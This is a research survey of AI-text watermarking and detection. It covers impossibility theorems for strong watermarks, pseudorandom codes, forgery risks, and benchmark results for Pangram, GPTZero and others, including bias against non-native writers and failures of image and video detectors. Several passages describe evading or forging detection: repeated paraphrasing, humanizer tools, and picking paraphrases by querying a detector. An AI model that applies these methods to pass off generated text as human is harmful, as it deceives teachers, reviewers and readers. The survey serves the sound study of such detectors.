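A watermark makes AI text different from human text in a way that anyone with the key can detect. The total variation distance (TV) between the two can then be close to 1, so the bound for unmarked text doesn't prevent reliable detection. However, rewriting the text can make the watermark harder to detect. In one test by Sadasivan and colleagues on passages of about 300 tokens, repeated paraphrasing reduced detection of a green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well.

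Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any better design could prevent this. They call a watermark weak if it resists a specified range of changes, and strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse.

Their theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still as good a response to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that a long enough series of them can lead from one good answer to practically any other. Under these assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even if the company keeps its key and detector secret.

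The conclusion follows from the need for a low false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags human essays must leave most good essays on a topic unflagged, whichever key it uses. After enough small changes, a watermarked essay no longer depends on the version the model wrote, and so no longer depends on the key. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than any other good essay.

The attacker in this argument does not have to preserve the text's meaning. A student may be satisfied with any essay that earns the same grade, but someone who wants to spread a particular false claim has less freedom. If "quality" includes staying faithful to the original, fewer versions qualify, and it may not be possible to get from one to another through small changes.

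The assumption about judging quality is realistic for text, because checking an answer is usually no harder than writing it, and a model that writes good essays can also grade them. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumption to become realistic for images and sound too.

The assumption about small changes is less certain. It fails if a question has only one right answer, but then the answer can't carry a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the assumption should hold wherever watermarking is feasible. That does not quite follow, because a topic can have many good essays without a series of small changes that leads from one to another and keeps the quality equally high. Even if such a series exists, it may be too long to be practical.

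Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks, using a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The average z-score of a green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to detect even at a false positive rate of 5%. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original texts only slightly, but this comparison included only texts whose watermark the attack had removed.

They expect more capable models to favour attackers, because a model that can follow a detailed request more exactly has fewer suitable answers to choose from, which leaves less room for a watermark. They still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating less convenient.

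### Undetectable watermarks

Other theorems show what watermarks can achieve, and they depend on an idea that also came up in the dispute about unmarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who proposed the green-list scheme, pointed out that computers choose words using seemingly random numbers calculated from a short starting value, the seed. A model can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person would almost never write one of them by accident. The TV between AI and human text is then nearly 1, so the bound on AUROC rules out nothing.

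Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector without the seed cannot use this difference, because no efficient program can tell the output of a good random-number generator from true randomness. They proved that their bound still holds for every efficient detector, apart from a negligible correction.

An undetectable watermark is a pattern in a model's seemingly random choices that the company can detect with a key. No efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, even after seeing many answers. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined this property and built the first text watermarks that have it.

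This is a stronger guarantee than "distortion-free", which applies to one answer at a time and allows patterns across several answers. It also protects quality, because any efficient test that showed marked answers were worse or less varied would also detect the watermark.

Editing could easily defeat the first undetectable watermarking scheme. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) quantifies the trade-off between undetectability and resistance to editing for watermarks that calculate each choice from the previous ℓ bits. Such watermarks survive only if the fraction of bits changed is well below 1/ℓ, so a shorter context withstands more editing. But contexts start to repeat after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) answers, which makes the pattern visible. With a 20-bit context, this takes about 1,000 answers. With a 100-bit context, it takes about a quadrillion, but the watermark survives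 only if far fewer than one bit in 100 is changed.

### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn avoided this trade-off with what they call a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that it survives damage, which is why a phone can read a stained QR code. This redundancy normally creates visible structure, but in a pseudorandom code only someone with the key can find it. To everyone else, the bits look random. For each answer, the model uses a fresh set of these bits in place of its ordinary random numbers.

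In their main construction, the key is a list of small groups of positions. The software chooses bits so that every group contains an even number of 1s, then flips some bits at random to hide the pattern. The detector reads the bits back from the text and counts the groups that are still even. In unrelated text, about half are even by chance. If each group has t positions and a share p of the bits is wrong, the expected share of even groups is

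1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2

For groups of five positions, this gives:

| Wrong bits | Groups still even | Groups needed for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 16 |
| 10% | 66% | About 150 |
| 25% | 51.6% | About 16,000 |
| 40% | 50.02% | About 156 million |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

A text can't have more independent groups than bits, so a watermark that has to survive heavy editing needs very long texts.

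Christ and Gunn proved that their watermark can withstand random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50%. If the text has few repeated words, the watermark can also withstand random deletion of any fixed share below 100%. In both cases, the remaining text must be long enough and have enough entropy. The watermark is "robust" only in this sense, which does not cover an editor who keeps rewriting until little of the original is left. It is therefore weak by Zhang and colleagues' definition, so their theorem is compatible with Christ and Gunn's.

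Low entropy causes errors even before anyone edits the text. If the next word is nearly certain, the model writes it regardless of the code's bit, and the detector may read the wrong bit. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that the code must tolerate these errors and any later edits combined. It also shows that anyone who builds a robust, undetectable watermark has built a pseudorandom code.

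The proof that the bits look random depends on a cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise. Under this assumption, no efficient program can distinguish slightly corrupted solutions of certain equations from random bits. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still gives a version of it as the basis for these codes. Such assumptions can turn out to be wrong. Christ and Gunn also offered a proof from a second assumption, which a reviewer pointed out was false for the numbers they had initially chosen. They changed the numbers, and their results still held.

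### How much corruption any code can bear

The 50% limit in the table applies to every code made of bits. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, consider content as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q. They assume that the detector almost never flags a string unrelated to the key, and that an attacker changes each symbol independently. No watermark can then reliably survive changes to more than a share

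1 − 1/q

of the symbols. The limit is 50% for bits and 75% for an alphabet of four symbols, and it does not depend on the attacker's computing power.

To see why, suppose an attacker replaces every symbol with one chosen at random from the q possible symbols. On average, a fraction 1/q of the symbols stay the same and 1 − 1/q change. The resulting string is completely random and contains no trace of the original, so a detector that flagged it would also flag random strings that never had a watermark.

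Accepting more false alarms would help very little, because a detector allowed to wrongly flag half of all unrelated strings would miss about half of the marked ones after this much corruption. Francati and colleagues also describe a simple code that works at any corruption rate below the limit, so nobody can prove a stricter limit under the same assumptions. Christ and Gunn's code for bits is as robust as possible by this measure.

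The limit depends on what counts as a symbol. If the symbols are tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 99.999%, which is hardly a restriction. But Christ and Gunn's watermark uses bits as symbols, so its limit is 50%.

Francati and colleagues then tested an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song that uses a pseudorandom code. The watermark stores the code in the plus and minus signs of the 16,384 numbers from which the Stable Diffusion generator starts. The detector estimates these signs from the finished picture and typically gets about 10% wrong, even if nobody has edited the picture. Heavy JPEG compression raised the error to 32%, but the watermark was still detectable. A slight geometric edit that left the picture looking almost the same raised the error to nearly 50%, and detection failed in every one of more than 1,000 tests.

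The theorem does not make this failure inevitable. Francati and colleagues acknowledge that it covers independent changes to single symbols, whereas a geometric edit affects all of them in a coordinated way. A detector that could first realign the picture might still find the watermark. Google trained SynthID's networks on spatial changes, and the watermark survived them in the company's own tests.

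### Robustness against forgery

A watermark that survives small changes can also help a forger. Suppose a company's model writes a marked answer that calls a medicine safe for children, and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". A robust detector still finds the mark, so the new claim seems to come from the company. To reject the altered answer, a detector would have to be sensitive to a single changed word, as a digital signature is, but then it would also fail to find the mark after harmless corrections.

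Logs have the same problem if they accept inexact matches. Sadasivan and colleagues tested a detector that searches a log for passages with a similar meaning. In every case they tried, once the log contained an AI paraphrase of a human text, the detector flagged the human original too.

A forger may instead learn the watermark's pattern and apply it to new text. Sadasivan and colleagues studied a large amount of marked output and could then write text that a green-list detector mistook for the model's. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so the forgeries nearly always scored higher than real AI text.

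An undetectable watermark helps here because it leaves no pattern that someone without the key could efficiently learn. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) pursues this approach with two separate constructions. The practical one performed well on two small models, but the formal proof of undetectability applies to the other, which is theoretical. Neither construction would prevent someone from changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a genuine answer.

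Christ and Gunn's solution is to give one watermark two checks. A public check identifies passages that the model produced, and no efficient forger can make it attribute other text to the model. A secret detector still recognises the watermark after the text has been edited. A newspaper could use the public check to confirm a quotation from a chatbot. The secret detector would be more useful for text that someone has reworked, though its result would be weaker evidence of what the model originally wrote.

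### Public detectors

Public detectors help honest users but also let attackers test their changes. Sadasivan and colleagues measured how much this testing helps attackers, using an older OpenAI detector for text without watermarks. Paraphrasing each AI text once lowered the detector's true positive rate from 100% to about 92%, at a false positive rate of 1%. When the researchers used the detector's scores to pick the lowest-scoring of ten paraphrases, the true positive rate fell to 80%.

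Access to a detector can also invalidate a mathematical guarantee, as Lee and Chang showed for an image watermark. A leaked or imitated detector can have the same effect as an official one. Similarly, *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* concludes that if attackers can query a watermark's detector, the underlying code must withstand attackers who can query the code's decoder.

Limiting the number of checks per account works less well against attackers who can prepare their checks in advance. Lee and Chang point out that these attackers can divide the checks among many accounts. Dividing them is harder when each check depends on the result of the last. Showing only a yes or no instead of a score would reveal less to attackers, but honest users couldn't tell a borderline result from a clear one.

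## Pangram and other detectors of unmarked text

A teacher with a suspicious essay usually can't check it for a watermark. The student may have used a model that adds none, and Anthropic and OpenAI let few people use their detectors. Detectors of unmarked text judge the words alone. Pangram, from the New York company Pangram Labs, has done best in most of the recent comparisons. Its commercial rivals include GPTZero, Originality.ai and Turnitin.

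### Scores from a language model's own probabilities

One family of detectors uses a language model as a measuring instrument. The model goes through the text and computes a probability for each token that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity of the text is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens each time. AI text tends to have low perplexity because it was written by a similar model that chose likely words. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used Meta's LLaMA 7B to measure the perplexity of texts in *RAID*, a large public test collection. Human texts averaged 9.1, ChatGPT's 3.4 and GPT-4's 5.0. But text from MPT, an open model without chat training, averaged 14.0, so a detector based only on low perplexity would have classified it as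 human.

DetectGPT, from 2023, compares a text x with slightly reworded copies x′ of itself. It computes

log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

One detection method compares how likely a language model finds a text with how likely it finds reworded copies. AI text tends to be near a local peak of probability, so almost any rewording makes it much less likely. Rewording human text makes less difference on average. The method is slow. Emi and Spero (2024) needed 100 reworded copies of each text to test it in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*.

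An essay about a strange topic has high perplexity whether a person or an AI wrote it. Binoculars corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the perplexity by the surprise expected at those points in the text, which it estimates from how much the predictions of two related models differ. A low ratio suggests AI. Suppose a recipe has a log perplexity of 1.6 and an expected surprise of 2.0, while a story about a talking lighthouse has a log perplexity of 2.4 and an expected surprise of 3.0. Both ratios are 0.8, although perplexity alone would make the story look more human.

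Methods that rely on probabilities can misclassify human documents that were in the language model's training data. The Declaration of Independence, for example, is highly predictable to a model that has practically memorised it.

### Pangram's training on hard negatives

The other family consists of classifiers, neural networks trained on labelled examples to tell AI text from human text. If the human examples are restaurant reviews and the AI examples are essays, the network may learn to separate them by subject. To make the network learn from differences in the writing instead, Emi and Spero, Pangram's founders, paired each human text with a "synthetic mirror". For a three-star review of a café, for example, a language model wrote another three-star review of the same café at about the same length.

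The dataset included about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, with 4 million set aside for testing. Adding more randomly chosen training examples stopped helping at about 40,000 per genre, and accuracy never rose above 98%. Most examples were so easy that the network learned nothing more from them.

To find harder examples, Emi and Spero ran the partly trained classifier on the rest of the human collection. These documents were all old enough to be human, so any that it labelled as AI were mistakes, called hard negatives. They added up to 10,000 hard negatives per genre to the training set, each with a new mirror, and trained the network again. They repeated this as long as it helped. On the documents set aside, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles.

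Here too, the network trains on each human article it misjudged together with a mirror, an AI article on the same subject. Without the mirrors, it could learn to call every encyclopedia article human.

### The failures of 2023

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI published a classifier trained on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topics. The pairing alone was not enough, and OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July because of its low accuracy. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of AI texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if one in ten essays were AI-written, about three quarters of the essays it flagged would have been human-written. It was also very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters.

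Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and these had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and constructions, which makes their sentences easier to predict.

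To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%. Because ChatGPT had reworded both sets, a flag was no longer clearly an error. But the same model's edits moved the flag rates in opposite directions, so the detectors were plainly responding more to vocabulary than to origin.

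The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

### Non-native writers and current detectors

Later tests found much less of this bias. Emi and Spero kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of Pangram's training and got no false positives on them. They also got none among 3,907 essays by American school pupils learning English, and about five (0.09%) among 5,600 by students at Asian universities. After an update in 2023, GPTZero still flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, or 1.1% excluding those it marked only as possibly AI.

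For longer texts, Pangram reports that its false positive rate is 0.02% on non-native English and zero on native English, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for Turnitin. In this comparison, Turnitin wrongly flags human text much more often, but at nearly the same rate for both groups.

These numbers come from a company that sells a detector and included 165,000 texts by English learners in its collection of human writing. The main independent evaluations are less help here because they sort texts by genre, not by the writer's first language. There is good evidence that low perplexity no longer automatically gets a person's writing flagged as AI-generated, at least with Pangram, but weaker evidence that every group of learners is equally safe from false flags.

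### From RAID to the tests of 2026

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists company claims of 99.98% accuracy on AI text for Pangram 3.0 and 99.76% average accuracy for GPTZero. Outside tests show how much such figures depend on the text tested.

The RAID collection contains more than 6 million AI texts from 11 models in eight genres, including news, recipes, poetry and scientific abstracts. The human texts average about 380 tokens. Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors and set each to flag 5% of human texts, except ZeroGPT, whose false positive rate could not be brought below about 17%. Originality.ai caught 85% of unaltered AI texts, Binoculars 80% and GPTZero 67%. Detection rates varied widely by model. GPTZero caught 99% of ChatGPT's texts but only 25% of MPT's. On news articles, Binoculars caught all of one model's texts but only 0.1% of those from another model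 with different settings.

RAID's models are now old, and the published comparison didn't include Pangram. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested it with newer ones at the University of Chicago. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to each. The genres ranged from Amazon reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000, with restaurant reviews, blogs, news and résumés in between. With the threshold in the middle of each detector's scale, the results were:

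| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa, an open classifier trained on GPT-2's output | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

Jabarian and Imas rank Pangram clearly first. At this threshold, though, GPTZero missed fewer AI texts from three of the four models, while wrongly flagging more human texts. Pangram's lead is larger in the part of the study where they used the test passages to choose the best threshold for each detector and genre, which a school can't do.

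They also sensibly propose that an institution first set the highest false positive rate it will accept, then compare how much AI text each detector misses under that cap. Pangram missed only about 1% of texts from most of the models even with a cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 human passages are too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000. Many of the passages also came from the sort of public collections Pangram uses, such as Amazon reviews and Project Gutenberg books, so it may have been trained on similar texts.

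The detectors were less accurate on short passages. Below 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human restaurant reviews, and GPTZero missed far more AI text than it did in longer passages.

In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human ones came from 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages. For each author, each model first wrote a passage in imitation of that person's style, then another on the same topic from a simple request:

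| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI passages missed, simple request | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction. The other two detectors had no false alarms in 495 passages, which is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Imitation was most effective in science, where each detector missed about a quarter of the passages or slightly more. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, and counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6%.

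Two smaller studies found similar results. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, and neither detector made a mistake. The human texts came from RAID, a public dataset, so the detectors may have been trained on them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors and put Pangram first and GPTZero second. Originality.ai caught more AI text than some rivals but also flagged more human text.

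Pangram 4 followed in July 2026. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human-written text in 24,000, a false negative rate of 0.34%, and an AUROC of 0.9916. A detector with those two error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.9966, so the figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts.

The largest outside check, from November, is *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, averaging around 750 words. One of its twelve researchers works at Pangram. Version 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 English documents reliably known to be human-written, as expected if the company's false-positive rate is right. It caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, so it missed about nine times as many as the company's figure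 for Pangram 4 suggests. Such a gap is normal when a detector is tested on texts outside its maker's own test set.

The same study shows that a specialised detector may no longer be necessary. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given one document at a time and a plain request to judge who wrote it, also caught 97%, with one false alarm in the 9,687. General models were poor at this until recently. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o's accuracy in 2024 was 55%, little better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. General models can also quote the passages behind a verdict, which gives an accused writer something specific to dispute. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram.

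### What happens when a new model appears

A classifier is trained on text from the models that exist at the time. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, examined what happens as newer models replace them. They had 23 models rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. The models condensed each abstract to its main points, then wrote a new abstract from those points.

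They first trained their own detectors, with a false positive rate of 1%. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. One trained only on the same company's earlier models usually still caught more than 85%, but such detectors caught only 27% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two models' vocabularies differed most from those of their predecessors. Age alone explained little, so checking a detector only once a year could overlook a new model whose text it mostly fails to catch.

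Training detectors on text from every model did not solve the problem. When the researchers ran 23 specialised detectors and counted a flag from any one of them, they wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models kept false alarms below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram also missed AI rewrites more often than it wrongly flagged human text. Version 3.3.2 flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%, but it classified 6.5% of GPT-5 rewrites and 80% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites as fully human. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences, compared with 27% in the social sciences. Pangram retired that version at the end of September 2026, so the figures don't apply directly to version 4.

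*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that, soon after GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of the model's scientific abstracts fully human. Version 3.3.2 did much better in May. Pangram acknowledged at the time that it had been labelling some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and promised never to fix this by wrongly flagging more human writing. A "human" verdict is therefore least reliable in the weeks after a major model release.

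### Paraphrases and rewriting tools

A person can try to avoid detection by altering text after a model has written it. In RAID, the effect depended on the detector. Replacing some words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 80% to 44% but raised Originality.ai's from 85% to 97%. Swapping some letters for lookalike characters cut Originality.ai's rate to 9% but hardly affected GPTZero's. Someone who doesn't know which detector a school uses therefore can't be sure a given change will help.

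Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, compared detectors with human readers on articles of under 1,000 words. Each column below covers 30 AI articles, and the last contains articles that OpenAI's o1-pro wrote under instructions to sound human:

| Share of AI articles caught | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, made to sound human |
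|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 73% | 7% |
| Majority of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Several companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human-written. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through one. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer texts and up to 21% of shorter ones.

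Training a detector on humanized text helps it catch such text. *One-Pager Brief on Pangram Labs* reproduces results from a Pangram paper in which humanizers cut GPTZero's detection rate from 96% to 35% and Binoculars' from 94% to 30%. The rate for an ordinary version of Pangram fell from 100% to 73%, but a version trained on humanized text still caught 94%. The Decoder reported that the company claims a rate of almost 99% for Pangram 4 across 13 common humanizers.

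Detectors that catch more humanized text may also wrongly flag more human writing. Pangram said in 2025 that some of its internal models caught humanized text almost perfectly but made more of these errors, so it didn't release them. In the test by Russell and colleagues, a version of Pangram trained on humanized text caught 97% of the articles in the last column instead of 90%, but flagged three of the 30 matching human articles instead of two.

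### Text that AI has only edited

Most benchmarks contain texts written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, but Desai and colleagues asked separately who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 97% of fully AI-written texts but only 81% of texts where AI had written up or polished a person's ideas.

Part of that difference comes from how the study defined AI prose. It counted any text that had passed through a language model, and in one collection the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.

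According to The Decoder, Pangram 3.0 showed paying customers separate categories for light and moderate AI help, while free users saw lightly assisted text labeled "human" and moderately assisted text labeled "AI-generated". The company admitted that it had no precise definition of the boundary between light and moderate help. Two writers who had used the same program in nearly the same way could therefore receive opposite verdicts.

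This is a problem for rules that allow AI for polishing but forbid it for writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that current detectors can't be used to enforce such a rule for peer reviews. A ban on all AI help is simpler to state, but enforcing it requires a detector that is sensitive to very small changes.

### Readers who know the style

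Russell and colleagues also found that people who often used chatbots for writing were much better at spotting AI-generated articles than people who didn't. Four people who never used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, judged 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used chatbots for writing and editing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

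The inexperienced readers treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and expected people to write more correctly than machines. The experienced readers knew which words and phrases chatbots overused at the time, and also noticed formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

The experienced readers' majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles across all five rounds. Individual readers were less reliable. One caught only five of o1-pro's 30 articles and none of those made to sound human, while another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the last round.

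The researchers had found one excellent reader and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, so the result applies to selected readers, not to chatbot users in general. The models also date from 2024, and a reader's knowledge of common AI phrases becomes outdated, as a classifier does. Each reader costs $2 per text, so a panel of five costs $10 per article, which may be reasonable for a book prize but not for every essay at a university.

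### Estimating a share and judging one author

A method can measure how common AI text is and still be of little use for judging any one author. Suppose a certain word appears in 1% of abstracts written without AI and 5% of those written with it. If the word appears in 2% of this year's abstracts, AI helped with a quarter of them, because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. But an abstract that contains the word has only a 62.5% chance of involving AI, and one without it still has a 24% chance.

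Researchers have used word frequencies in this way to study scientific papers. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that language models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024 and at least 13.5% of that year's biomedical abstracts.

A detector can also estimate a share by counting its flags. In November 2025, Pangram estimated that AI had generated 21% of the peer reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, a figure that *SnapJudge* (2026) cites. If q is the share flagged, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the true share is

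(q − F) / (T − F)

Suppose a detector flags 21% of reviews as AI-generated. If it flags 97% of AI-generated reviews (T) and 0.02% of human-written ones (F), the true AI-generated share would be 21.6%. Raising F fifty-fold, to 1%, lowers the true share only to 20.8%. The same change matters far more to individual reviewers, because among 10,000 reviews it would raise the number of people wrongly flagged from about 2 to about 79.

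Misses, by contrast, don't cause false accusations, but they can badly distort an estimated share. If T were only 60%, the same 21% of flags would mean a true share of 35%. Misses can even make a trend appear to go the wrong way. Suppose 30% of abstracts are AI rewrites. At the rates Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram 3.3.2, it would detect AI rewriting in about 28% of all abstracts if everyone used GPT-5 and about 6% if everyone switched to Muse-Glimmer. AI use would appear to collapse when only the model had changed.

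Some institutions already act on detectors' verdicts about individual texts. In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS screened its track for position papers with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions without review, or 18.4% of the track, which implies about 970 submissions. If the false positive rate was the 0.02% found on *PNAS* abstracts, Pangram would be expected to wrongly flag fewer than one paper even if people had written them all. But that rate may not apply to position papers, because they argue a case rather than summarise results. An author who used AI only to polish the language could also dispute what a flag means.

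Students face repeated checks, so their risk of a false flag adds up. Pangram puts Turnitin's false positive rate on non-native English at 1.4%. At that rate, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a 43% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.02%, the chance is under 1%. Both calculations assume independent errors, which is wrong for a student whose natural style the detector mistakes for AI.

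Professional writers can face accusations too. In May 2026, a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The writer was cleared of misconduct, and the story went on to win the overall prize. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, because the latest models are now so accurate at detecting AI text.

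When a detector almost never flags human work, its "AI" verdict is strong evidence that a model wrote the text. A "human" verdict is weaker evidence in an accused writer's favour, because the text could still come from a model that imitated someone's style or is too new for the detector to recognise. The writer therefore needs evidence from outside the finished text, such as drafts and notes. Pangram offers a tool that replays the history of a Google document and shows whether someone typed the text or pasted it in.

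The people who build and test detectors also advise caution in using them. In 2024, when detectors were much worse, Dugan and colleagues opposed any use of them for punishment. Emi and Spero strongly discourage schools from treating Pangram's result as the only evidence of misconduct.

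## Detectors for unmarked images, video and music

Like text detectors, forensic detectors for pictures, video and sound have the weakness that they learn only from the generators that exist when they are trained. Social networks also shrink and recompress uploaded pictures and videos, which can erase the traces a detector needs, whereas copying text leaves its words intact.

### What the detectors look for

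Many image generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it into a full picture, which can leave a regular pattern in the pixels. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 10, 40 and 20, and the software doubles the row by copying each one to give 10, 10, 40, 40, 20, 20. The differences between neighbours are 0, 30, 0, −20 and 0, so every second difference is zero. Real generators smooth the result, but a faint pattern can remain. A Fourier transform, which separates a picture into repeating patterns of different widths, shows this pattern as a peak at one frequency. Music generators that expand a compact code into a sound wave can leave similar peaks in a recording.

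Other detectors check an image for the faint noise pattern that a camera leaves in its photographs. Generated images lack this pattern, which arises because the pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) notes that JPEG compression, resizing and cropping often destroy such low-level traces.

Mistakes in the scene itself survive compression better. In a picture lit by one lamp, for example, lines drawn from each shadow through the object that casts it should all meet at the lamp. In a video, lips should match the voice, and objects should move consistently from one frame to the next. Some detectors measure this movement, called optical flow. But generators make fewer of these mistakes as they improve.

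A newer type of detector uses a large vision model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Developers leave CLIP unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. Because CLIP has processed a huge variety of real photographs, its output may reflect features that real pictures share, and these don't depend on any one generator's flaws.

### Why a detector fails on the next generator

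If all the AI images in a classifier's training set come from one generator, the easiest difference to learn may be a flaw of that generator. The classifier is then likely to label images from a new generator without that flaw as human-made.

In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) trained six detectors on real photographs and on images from two generators, StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL. All six caught at least 93% of new images from those two generators. StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, uses a method of enlarging images designed to avoid StyleGAN2's flaws. The three detectors that rely on pixel-level traces caught at most 2% of StyleGAN3 faces, while the two built on CLIP caught 82% and 96%.

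A detector sometimes learns a difference that has nothing to do with the pictures. Skyra is a video detector built on a multimodal model, a language model that can also process images. It receives a clip's frames and the time of each one. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of Skyra caught 34% of a generator's clips when their lengths varied, but 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. In Skyra's training data, a last frame timed at exactly five seconds was correlated with the "real" and "AI" labels, which probably explains the jump. When the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the advantage for five-second clips almost disappeared. Skyra's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI clips caught and the share of real clips accepted,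 fell from 68.5% to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

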